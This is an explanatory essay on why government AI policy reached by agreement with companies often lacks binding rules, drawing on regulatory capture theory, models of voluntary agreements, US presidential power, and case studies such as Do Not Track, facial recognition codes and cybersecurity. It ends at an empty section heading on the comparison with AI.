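# Why AI policy made by agreement with companies tends to lack binding rules

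## Why government AI measures can end up without binding rules

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, orders, standards and agreements through which governments try to influence how companies build and release AI systems. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time and are developed by a few companies. Some measures are binding rules, which are duties that a court or agency can enforce with penalties. The European Union's AI Act contains many of them. Other measures are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no penalty of their own if a company breaks them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists several, including the promises the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, a Canadian code, and the commitments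 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

A US president can call the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House and expect them to come, but such meetings often produce only promises. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), officials and executives negotiated the 2023 commitments between themselves, without public deliberation or authorization from a legislature. This reliance on requests is a little odd, given how much power the government has over other industries.

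Three common explanations are that companies have too much influence over government, that agreements need the consent of everyone who signs them, and that presidents lack the legal power to do more. All three could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies, so it matters how much each one explains.

### Pledges, codes, orders, rules and statutes

Announcements of AI policy tend not to distinguish between instruments with very different legal force. The table sorts these instruments by whom they bind and what happens when someone fails to comply. In the table, "statutory authority" means power that a legislature has given an agency or president by law.

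| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A company, often at a government's request | Nobody, in law | Bad publicity | The company changes its mind |
| Code of conduct or practice | A government, an industry or both | Nobody in law, unless a statute gives the code legal effect | Bad publicity, or whatever that statute provides | A signatory withdraws, or the drafters revise it |
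| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; companies only through an existing legal power | Discipline for officials; for companies, the penalty in the underlying statute | Any later president revokes it |
| Agency rule | An agency with statutory authority | Companies within the reach of that authority | Fines, orders, lawsuits | The agency goes through a new rulemaking, Congress overrides it, or a court strikes it down |
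| Statute | A legislature | Whomever the text covers | Penalties that courts or agencies impose | The legislature repeals it, or a court strikes it down |

Voluntary and binding measures can overlap. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may also violate a general law, such as the US ban on deceptive business practices, but any penalty then comes from that law. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) quotes the European Commission's explanation that its code on labeling AI-generated content is voluntary, while the labeling duties in the AI Act are legal obligations. A company that declines to sign the code must therefore still obey the Act.

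Executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies, cause the most confusion because they look like law. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Liu (2026) places them somewhere between the "soft law" of voluntary standards and the "hard law" of statutes, partly because a president can cancel them with a signature.

### Company influence

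Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's interest prevails over the public's in policy because of influence on the people who make it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's 2014 definition, which Carleton University's *Regulatory Capture* reproduces, adds that this must happen consistently or repeatedly, and that the industry must bring it about by its own intent or action. A looser definition, which *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* credits to the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, covers any process in which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that supervise them.

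The stricter definition is more useful for AI policy. A weak measure that pleases the companies is not enough to show capture, because officials may have lacked the power to go further or honestly thought a rule would do harm.

The economic argument goes back to George Stigler of the University of Chicago, who wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." (Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.) He reasoned that a policy may bring a few firms a large gain while costing each member of the public very little. The firms then have good reason to hire lobbyists, fund campaigns and follow the issue for years, while an ordinary voter would spend more on understanding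 the policy than they could save by defeating it.

Stigler's example was the US quota on oil imports, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He thought voters would reject it if they were informed and could decide directly, but people instead elect representatives who handle hundreds of questions at once. A representative who turns down ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back an opponent, and few voters will reward the refusal.

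Stigler looked at the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. Limits were looser in states with many farm trucks, in states with good roads, and in states where trucks competed less with trains because the average rail journey was long. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, as he acknowledged. An essay in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the article's main fault. Moss and Carpenter conclude from later research that capture varies in degree and kind, and that the evidence for the old view that incumbents inevitably capture their regulators is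 no longer compelling.

Stigler was mostly writing about industries that want regulation. He argued that any industry with enough political power will try to use the state to keep new rivals out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let in a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Capture can therefore produce too little regulation or the wrong sort. Leading companies have reason to oppose a safety rule that would mainly cost them money, but they may ask for one if small competitors would struggle more with the cost.

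Even useful rules can favor established firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: US drug approval requires costly proof of safety and effectiveness, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the bank safety reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Voluntary schemes can also favor insiders. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* raises this worry about the June 2026 executive order on AI, under which developers and officials together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models. Because both binding rules and voluntary schemes can favor insiders, the number of binding rules is a poor measure of regulatory capture.

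Companies can also influence officials through different channels. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews economists' models of several, including the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, lobbying that supplies information, and coercive pressure. For AI policy, it helps to distinguish corrupt influence, dependence on industry expertise, and an outlook that officials share with companies.

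Corrupt influence is an exchange in which an official decides in a company's favor and gets something in return, which need not be a bribe. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, a firm may do better by offering lucrative jobs to former regulators, because current regulators can see that the firm rewards those who favor it. This practice is hard to police, since no one has to make an explicit deal.

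Agencies often lack the staff and knowledge to regulate a new technology, so they turn to the industry for guidance. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) notes this problem in arguing against technology-specific laws. The dependence can be extreme with AI, because the company that built a model may be the only organization that has tested it before release. Its staff can act in good faith and tell officials the truth, yet still leave out whatever they did not think to test.

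A shared outlook, which scholars sometimes call cultural capture, is harder to identify than corrupt influence or dependence on company expertise. Officials and executives may have studied together, worked at the same firms and come to the same view of what counts as a reasonable rule, without anyone trading favors. A ban on taking industry jobs after government service might reduce corrupt influence, and government laboratories with their own testers would reduce the dependence on company expertise, but neither would do much about officials who agree with the companies. Telling these three influences apart, and telling them from honest disagreement, requires evidence of what officials would have done without them.

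### The need for consent

Suppose that no company has any improper influence at all. An agreement could still come out weak, because everyone has to sign it.

In 1980, the political scientist Arild Underdal described what he called the law of the least ambitious program in international negotiations. Where all significant parties have to agree, and they judge a measure only on its own merits, they will adopt only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party." The result is usually called a lowest-common-denominator outcome. According to Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), the law assumes that decisions need unanimity, that each state acts on the consequences it expects, and that each cares only about its own gains and losses.

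They also describe ways around Underdal's law. Underdal himself later restricted it to "pivotal" parties, those without whom the agreement would fail. The Kyoto climate protocol took effect without the United States, so even a superpower is not always pivotal. Side-payments can also help. In talks on a European directive on pollution from large power plants, other governments isolated the United Kingdom, the most reluctant country, by compensating its former allies. Some bodies vote by majority, but in the environmental regimes for which Hovi and Sprinz give figures, unanimity or consensus was the working rule in 79% of cases, though the formal rules called for it in only 47%.

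A government can impose a law on companies, though not on other countries, so what a company will volunteer depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled this for pollution agreements. Their key variable is the legislative threat, which is the chance, as companies see it, that a binding law will follow if they do not agree to act. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they found that with a single firm there is always some deal that both sides prefer to risking legislation, and that a higher chance of legislation generally raises the amount of cleanup in the deal. With several firms, the temptation to leave the cleanup to others makes a deal less likely. Later models build on their 1998 journal article on the same question, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.

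The condition for a firm to accept is simple. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes from Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook, gives it in a form that amounts to

v ≤ p × m × (c_m / c_v)

where v is the voluntary duty, m is the duty that the law would impose, p is the chance of the law, and c_m and c_v are the costs per unit of the legal and the voluntary duty. If the two cost the same per unit, the most a firm will volunteer is the chance of the law times the legal duty. If the voluntary route costs half as much, perhaps because the firm can choose its own methods, the limit doubles.

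When several companies must sign the same agreement, the one that thinks a law least likely can limit what the agreement requires. In an invented example, a bill would require 60 days of testing before a company releases a frontier model. Three AI companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, put the bill's chance of passing at 50%, 25% and 10%. Each expects a signed agreement to stop the bill, and none gains any reputation by signing. Every day of testing costs a company the same amount, whether it is voluntary or required by law. Each company judges the bill by its expected cost, which is the cost of complying multiplied by the chance that the bill passes. Ash will then volunteer at most 30 days, Birch 15 and Cedar 6, so an agreement that all three must sign can require no more than 6 days.

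| Arrangement | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Total days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text, all three sign | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| One text, Cedar stays out | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| One text, every estimate rises by 20 percentage points | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| A separate duty for each company | 30 | 15 | 6 | 51 |
| The bill passes | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |

If Cedar is left out, the duty for the other two more than doubles and Cedar tests nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied this kind of free-riding with a numerical example of two identical polluters. The regulator threatens a tax unless the two together cut emissions from 20 units to 16. Each firm would earn 64 after the tax. If one firm makes the whole cut alone, it earns 84 and the other earns 100. The firm that cuts earns less than its rival but more than it would under the tax, so the target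 is still met. This works for pollution because one firm's cut can replace another's. But extra testing at Ash doesn't check Cedar's model, and if Cedar has the most capable model of the three, an agreement without Cedar fails at much of its purpose.

A stronger threat helps only if it worries the least worried company, which here is Cedar. If every company's estimate rises by 20 points, Cedar's goes from 10% to 30% and the common text goes from 6 days to 18. If only Ash became more worried, even to the point of certainty, the text would stay at 6 days. Officials also cannot see these estimates, so Ash has every reason to bluff by sounding as unworried as Cedar.

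With separate duties, the more worried companies do more. De Vries, an economist at the University of Stirling, gets a similar result in a model of negotiated agreements, where the firms that would save the most by avoiding regulation take the largest share of the cuts. The problem in the AI case is competition. Ash would have to hold its model back for 30 days while Cedar waited 6, and Ash may care more about the 24-day gap than about the cost of the tests. The example leaves out this competition, as does Underdal's assumption that each party looks only at its own results.

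The result also depends on other assumptions. If signing earned Cedar goodwill worth 4 days of testing, Cedar would agree to as many as 10 days. If the early days add little work because companies already run some tests, they may promise roughly what they were already doing.

In Kolstad's model, the regulator also turns down any deal worth less to it than trying to pass a law. Officials who cared only about days of testing and gave the bill a 25% chance would value that attempt at 15 days per company, so they would refuse a deal for 6 days. They would sign if they thought the chance was 10% or lower, or if they wanted something else from the deal, such as certainty, speed or a signing ceremony. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, add that a deal saves the regulator the effort of getting a law through the legislature. They also find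 that a firm can exploit this by cleaning up a little early, on its own. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and tries less hard to get one, so a law becomes less likely.

Lobbying against a bill can also weaken the pledge negotiated in its place. If lobbyists persuade Congress to cut the bill from 60 days to 20, the most that Ash, Birch and Cedar will volunteer falls to 10, 5 and 2 days, even though nobody has lobbied the officials negotiating the pledge. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, adds lobbying to the model and finds two opposing effects. Lobbying weakens the law that the firm fears, but it also costs money, and a firm may accept a stricter agreement to save that expense. Glachant also drops the assumption that firms keep their word. The only punishment for a broken promise is a later law, so a firm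 that cares little about future costs may sign simply to buy time.

It is uncertain how much of this holds for AI companies, since the models come from pollution control. But Dawson and Segerson cite real agreements that followed threats, including agreements in the German energy sector after talk of a carbon tax and in Norway after talk of a packaging tax. Segerson's 2018 review of the later literature, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them.

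### The limits of a president's power

The law usually does not allow a president to skip the bargaining by issuing an order with penalties attached. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1952, during the Korean War. President Harry Truman, facing a strike, had ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. The Court ruled 6–3 against Truman, holding that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

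Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case, which sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done. The president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

For AI, this means a president cannot make companies get a license before releasing a model just by issuing an order. Just Security argues that the June 2026 order could not lawfully have required licenses without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would have blocked any attempt. Congress has given presidents power to control exports, with civil and criminal penalties for violations, but no such statute plainly covers the release of an AI model within the country. A president's power over AI companies therefore depends a good deal on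 which existing laws happen to apply.

Presidents can also apply pressure by attaching conditions to the federal government's software purchases, grants and visas. Just Security mentions a compact that the second Trump administration offered to universities, which was voluntary on paper but came with explicit and implicit threats to their funding and visa approvals. A company may fear losing a government contract more than it fears a bill stalled in Congress. Companies may therefore not have felt free to refuse measures that official documents call "voluntary."

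An order is also easy to undo. Liu notes that the Trump administration rescinded its predecessor's orders on AI oversight. A company deciding whether to spend money on compliance has to consider that the next president may drop the scheme. Agency rules last longer, because an agency normally has to give notice, take public comments and explain itself before it changes one. The same procedures discourage agencies from making rules in the first place. Dickinson describes how rulemaking has become so slow and so exposed to lawsuits that agencies increasingly avoid it and issue informal guidance instead, which is not binding.

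That leaves Congress, which proposes many more bills than it passes. Dickinson cites a count of over 150 federal bills on AI in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025. Liu gives the example of the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require a risk review before companies deploy AI in areas such as employment and housing. Its sponsor introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, but it had not reached a floor vote as of September 2026. A record like this makes every company think legislation is less likely. It also leaves a president without a statute to rely on, and so more dependent on companies' consent.

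These explanations make different predictions. If the main obstacle is a lack of legal power, presidents should impose binding rules where a statute already lets them. If it is the need for companies' consent, agreements should match what the most reluctant signatory wanted, and get stricter when that company drops out or legislation becomes more likely. Capture is harder to test because companies can also lobby over whether Congress grants the legal power.

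### The case for voluntary measures

A government may also choose a voluntary measure because it thinks that a binding rule would be worse, at least for now.

Speed is the most obvious reason. Officials and companies can write a pledge in weeks, while a bill on a fast-moving technology may be out of date before it leaves committee, as Liu says. A voluntary text is also easier to amend. Companies can choose how to meet a goal, which lowers their costs, and they may resist standards less if they helped write them.

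It can also be hard to decide what a binding rule should say. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would best reveal a dangerous model, and a statute that required the wrong ones would have been hard to change. Dickinson thinks that early laws tend to lock in early designs and protect incumbents, and that general law already covers much of what an AI statute would address. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and people can sue over many kinds of harm. AI is therefore subject to law even without its own statute, but this argument is weaker for harms so large that no lawsuit could make up for them.

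Liu defends voluntary measures as a trial stage, in which governments test a framework cheaply and then turn the parts that work into law. Liu thinks someone has to plan for the second step from the start, because it does not happen by itself. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* is more pessimistic and predicts that firms will drop voluntary practices once these become costly or strategically risky, unless law or some institution compels firms to keep them.

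A government also learns very little from a trial if its officials cannot see the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that the only check on the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies, including those of 2023, is the companies' own reporting, and that companies revise their commitments unilaterally. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates how feasible AI controls are under different forms of governance, concludes that the verification measures it covers need a trusted outside body to certify the results, which companies that regulate themselves do not have. A government could provide that body and leave the rest of the scheme voluntary, as long as the companies agreed to give the testers access.

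## Earlier technology policy: web tracking, facial recognition and cybersecurity

In the 2010s, well before they began making AI policy, US officials relied on voluntary measures for web tracking, facial recognition, and protecting power grids and pipelines from hackers. Enough time has passed to see the results, and some of what officials first requested is now law.

### Do Not Track

A web page often loads material from companies the visitor has never heard of, such as advertising networks. These companies can recognize the same browser on many sites, usually with cookies (small files that sites store on the visitor's computer), and build a profile of the person's interests. In 2007 ten consumer groups asked for a national Do Not Track list, like the one Americans can join to refuse telemarketing calls.

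The staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, backed Do Not Track in December 2010. Schneier's *FTC Privacy Report* (2010) quotes their suggestion of a persistent browser setting. Foley & Lardner noted the staff's complaint that the industry's own efforts on privacy had been "too slow," but according to Mondaq, the staff left open whether Congress or the industry should create the setting. The FTC could not easily create it alone, because no statute mentioned Do Not Track and, although the agency can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, its procedure for writing general rules about such practices is slow.

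The signal was easy to build, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reportedly needed only 13 lines of code. A browser with the setting switched on adds "DNT: 1" to each request it sends, which means that the user prefers not to be tracked. But the signal does not block anything. Ad networks could decide for themselves how to respond, as MediaPost's *Ad Industry Urges Web Standards Group To Abandon Do-Not-Track Effort* explained, so the setting limited tracking only as far as they agreed to honor it.

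At an event on February 23, 2012, the White House announced that online advertising networks were "committing to use Do Not Track technology," in a statement that W3C (2012) quoted. The advertisers' own promise was narrower. Digital Advertising Alliance's *White House, DOC AND FTC Commend DAA'S Self-Regulatory Program* (2012) said only that the alliance, which represents the main advertising trade associations, would start work on recognizing choices that people make in their browsers and expected to finish within nine months.

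In *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*, the alliance's managing director later gave the Senate the exact terms (Mastria, 2013). Companies would honor a signal only if the browser had explained its effect and the user had actively chosen it. They would ignore a signal that a browser maker or other software had switched on. Even after a valid choice, they could collect data for several purposes, including market research and product development. According to Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track*, a company that broke its pledge could face an FTC case for deception. But a company that used one of these exceptions would not have broken its pledge.

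A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, had to decide what the signal required. The group had been meeting since September 2011 and included advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy advocates. Outvoting companies would have achieved little, because they could ignore a standard they disliked. W3C's *Tracking Controversy* acknowledged that a voluntary standard needed "participation and agreement from all parties."

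The deal began to fail when Microsoft released a version of Internet Explorer with the signal on by default. Mastria told the Senate that this broke the White House agreement. The complaint had some basis, since the working group had itself agreed in June 2012 that browsers should not send the signal by default. Advertisers were also worried about how many users were sending it. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use* (2013) reports what Mike Zaneis, the general counsel of an advertising trade group, told the working group in July 2013. His members had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out from targeted advertising, but he said that position was "no longer tenable" because 20 to 25% of users were now sending the signal and he expected the share to approach 50%.

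The industry's existing opt-out tool was much less popular. A privacy advocate estimated in April 2013 that it had fewer than 2 million users, in a country of more than 300 million people. Supporters of the tool said that people who learned how targeted advertising worked often decided to keep receiving it. Honoring an opt-out cost advertisers little while hardly anyone used it, but they withdrew the offer when a large share of the public seemed likely to take it up.

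### What counted as tracking

The working group then had to choose between two definitions of "tracking." Under a June 2013 draft, a company tracked someone if, after delivering a page, it kept or used data it could link to that person or device, though some uses were exempt. Under the advertisers' proposal, tracking covered only the list of sites or pages a person had visited. A company could delete the list, keep the conclusions it had drawn from it, and continue showing targeted ads.

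Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234, which might carry a score of 4 for interest in off-road vehicles and 14 for likely flower buyers. Under the definition, keeping those scores would not count as tracking, even for someone who had switched on Do Not Track. David Singer of Apple objected that the definition departed substantially from the group's earlier work. An association of online publishers, whose members also earn some of their revenue from advertising, thought it would not meet consumers' expectations.

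The co-chairs chose the June draft on July 15, 2013, but only as a basis for more talks. CNNMoney (2013) counted 25 major disagreements still to settle, including the meaning of "tracking." The advertising alliance quit on September 17. In its letter, it complained that the group had still not defined tracking or agreed on what harm it was trying to prevent. It also thought a technical standards body was the wrong place to make public policy. Swire (2013), a law professor who had recently left as co-chair, replied the same day that he no longer saw a workable path to a standard with active support from both sides. Consumer Watchdog recorded that when the group polled its members on whether to disband, 20 were in favor and 22 against, with both advertisers and privacy advocates among those in favor.

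The group failed to agree on even the weak standard that Underdal's law would predict. Under that law, the least enthusiastic party sets the terms, but this is only possible if every party prefers some version of the text to no agreement. The privacy advocates could also refuse, and they preferred no standard to one that let companies keep profiling people while claiming to honor Do Not Track.

Company influence may explain some of the difficulty, but companies' interests differed. MIT Technology Review's *Ad Men and Browser Geeks Collide over Web Protocols* pointed out that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had representatives at the W3C and also paid for membership in advertising groups. The largest web companies had less to lose from a strong standard than small ad networks did, because the W3C group had accepted looser rules for data that a site collects from its own visitors, and popular sites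 collect plenty of it. A strong standard might therefore have helped some of the biggest firms, much as Stigler would have expected.

The group continued with lower expectations until January 2019. Its last document, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), defines tracking as collecting data on someone's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context where it arose. But it sets no requirements for how a company must treat a user who objects to tracking. Too few companies had adopted the signal to justify further work, and Jia (2019) announced the group's closure.

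California revived the idea by law. A 2013 state statute had required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track signals but let them ignore the signals. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, gave residents the right to stop businesses from selling their data. Regulations issued that August required businesses that sell data to treat a browser signal as a valid opt-out. Developers built a new signal for this purpose, the Global Privacy Control, which works almost the same way as Do Not Track. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general that included ignoring these signals.

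Not every browser offered the signal, and in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring all browsers to offer it from January 1, 2027. A year earlier, he had vetoed a broader version that also covered phone operating systems. California's task was easier than the W3C group's in that its legislators could write their own definition of a sale of data and pass it by majority vote, without the agreement of the companies that would have to obey it.

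### Facial recognition

The Commerce Department used a similar process for facial recognition. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited companies, trade associations and privacy groups to write a code for commercial uses. The NTIA could host the talks but had no power to regulate the technology. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the goal was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" that would apply the Obama administration's privacy principles. The FTC would handle any enforcement, as with the advertisers' pledge.

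The meetings began in February 2014. After 16 months, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out together over consent. In a joint statement that EFF (2015) published, they said that in many settings companies should identify people by their faces only with permission. The industry representatives would not agree to require permission in any specific situation, even when a company that someone has never heard of identifies them by name as they walk down a public street.

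Some companies already behaved better than this, switching on facial recognition only for customers who chose it. Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy center at Georgetown University's law school, was referring to them when he told Computerworld that the trade associations had taken a position "less protective of privacy than the companies they represent." An association has to keep all its members reasonably happy, including any that plan to do what the others avoid. If it negotiates for everyone, the least willing member can keep the terms weak without attending the meetings, much as Cedar does in the testing example. The associations may also have wanted to protect uses that no one had yet thought of.

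Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, gave the simpler explanation that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might limit their current or future business. President Obama had asked Congress for a general privacy law, but Congress showed little sign of passing one. In terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, the legislative threat was low. Carl Szabo, a lawyer for the trade group NetChoice, was more optimistic about the talks and told Computerworld that the participants had made a lot of progress on matters other than consent.

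The remaining participants finished their code, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, in June 2016. Almost all of it is advice, and it does not require companies to ask for consent. Companies are "encouraged" to publish their policies and to post a notice where they use the technology on their premises. They are also encouraged to consider whether people are enrolled voluntarily and whether the data could affect someone's access to a job or a loan, but they need not reach any particular conclusion. A company that identifies people is encouraged to give them some control over the sharing of their data, but this covers only sharing with unaffiliated third parties that do not already have it.

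This made the promised enforcement rather empty. The FTC can show that a company lied about deleting data after 30 days, but it would struggle to show that a company had failed to consider something. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) called the text proof that the country needed privacy laws. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group, said in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* that 28 months of discussion had taught it more about how the technology would have to fit with consumers' expectations.

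The trade associations had already refused to accept consent rules before the advocates walked out, so if the advocates had stayed, the talks would probably have deadlocked again rather than produced a stronger code. The walkout let the companies agree among themselves on a weak code. In Do Not Track, the advertisers left instead, and the people who remained could write a stricter standard but could not make the advertisers follow it.

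Illinois already had a binding rule on consent. Since 2008, state law has required companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces. The law covers far fewer people than a national code would have, but it lets them sue for damages. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such suit over its software for tagging faces in photos.

The code also excluded security uses, such as catching shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over this kind of use. It alleged that the company's system wrongly flagged customers as likely thieves because the company had not taken reasonable precautions, and it barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency relied on its old general power over unfair practices, which supports Dickinson's argument that general law can cover new technology. However, the settlement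 came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system.

### Cybersecurity

Private companies own most of the US power grid, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. In 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a bill to make some of these companies meet minimum security standards, which officials would develop with the industries concerned. According to Power Magazine, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups saw this as excessive government interference. The sponsors gave way and made the standards voluntary. The revised Cybersecurity Act also encouraged companies and the government to share information about threats, as Nextgov's *Cybersecurity bill fails to advance in Senate* (2012) reported.

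The Chamber still opposed the bill. A supporter complained in the Congressional Record that the sponsors had dropped the mandatory provisions against their own judgment and got nothing in return. The Chamber quoted a security executive who thought the bill "would put a federal agent inside most of these businesses' data centers." Businesses that shared this view presumably did not expect the voluntary standards to stay voluntary. They may also have seen no need to compromise if they expected the bill to fail.

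The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 failed in August 2012, when the Senate voted 52–46 to end debate, short of the 60 votes required. A second attempt in November failed 51–47, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*. Besides lobbying, the bill faced a dispute over procedure. Republicans complained that Democrats had rushed it and left too little time for debate, while Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Republicans for refusing to agree on a short list of amendments. A majority voted to proceed both times, but the 60-vote rule allowed a minority of senators to block the bill. The need for consent can therefore weaken or block a statute as well as a voluntary agreement.

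President Obama then did what he could without Congress. In February 2013 he signed Executive Order 13636, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a cybersecurity framework with industry. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, sets technical standards and does not regulate companies. The first version of the framework, published a year later, divided security work into five functions, which were identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. NIST added a sixth in 2024, on how an organization's leaders govern its security. A company describes its current practice for each function, chooses a target and works out how to reach it. The framework sets no minimum level of security, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

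The order also told agencies that regulate critical infrastructure to report whether they had the authority to turn the framework into requirements. Obama could therefore push for binding rules only where Congress had already given agencies the power to make them. A president has much more control over the government's own agencies than over private companies, and in 2017 President Trump ordered every agency to use the framework.

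A lack of legal power is a weaker explanation for the voluntary approach to pipeline cybersecurity. A 2001 law put the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in charge of security for all kinds of transportation and let it issue emergency directives without the usual public comment. For years, though, the agency gave pipeline companies only voluntary guidelines. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel line to the US East Coast for several days. Less than three weeks later, the TSA ordered major pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours, and in July it ordered specific protections against attack.

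The agency had the same statutory authority before the attack as after it, so something else had held officials back. They may have deferred to the companies, lacked staff who understood pipeline computers, or sincerely believed that guidelines were enough. The agency's inaction before 2021 is consistent with any of these explanations, and anyone looking for capture in AI policy faces the same difficulty.

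Congress also passed a law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, that replaces voluntary reporting with mandatory reporting. Companies will have to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). If a company doesn't report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can subpoena it and ask the Justice Department to take it to court.

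The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency was originally due to finish the rule in the fall of 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA's proposal would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations (PwC, *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*, 2026), and many of them wanted changes. A partial government shutdown then delayed meetings that CISA had planned for the spring of 2026 until June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The agency has since sent the final rule to the White House budget office, which reviews major regulations, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. On November 10, 2026, Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still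 awaiting review, which left companies with no duty to report under the law more than four and a half years after the president signed it.

### What studies of voluntary programs found

None of these episodes shows how companies would have behaved without a voluntary program. Economists have tried to measure this for the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US chemical trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that all its members had to adopt. In its early years the program had no outside inspectors or explicit penalties.

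King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared chemical companies in the program with those outside it, using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 firms. US law requires such plants to report their toxic emissions each year. King and Lenox weighted these emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the program. After it began, its members also improved more slowly than other companies, even though the industry as a whole was getting cleaner.

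Members may have differed from other companies in ways that would have slowed their progress anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on about 3,300 plants up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from outside pressure to clean up, but this is hard to test.

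The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of more than two thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company that owns the plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies might therefore welcome advice on preventing explosions even without penalties. If AI companies behave the same way, voluntary standards should work better for protecting their models from theft than for limiting harm to other people.

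Outside checks may help too. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. Among several thousand US facilities, those that adopted it complied better with air pollution law than they otherwise would have. But that law was already binding, so the voluntary standard helped companies obey it rather than replacing it.

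### The comparison with AI

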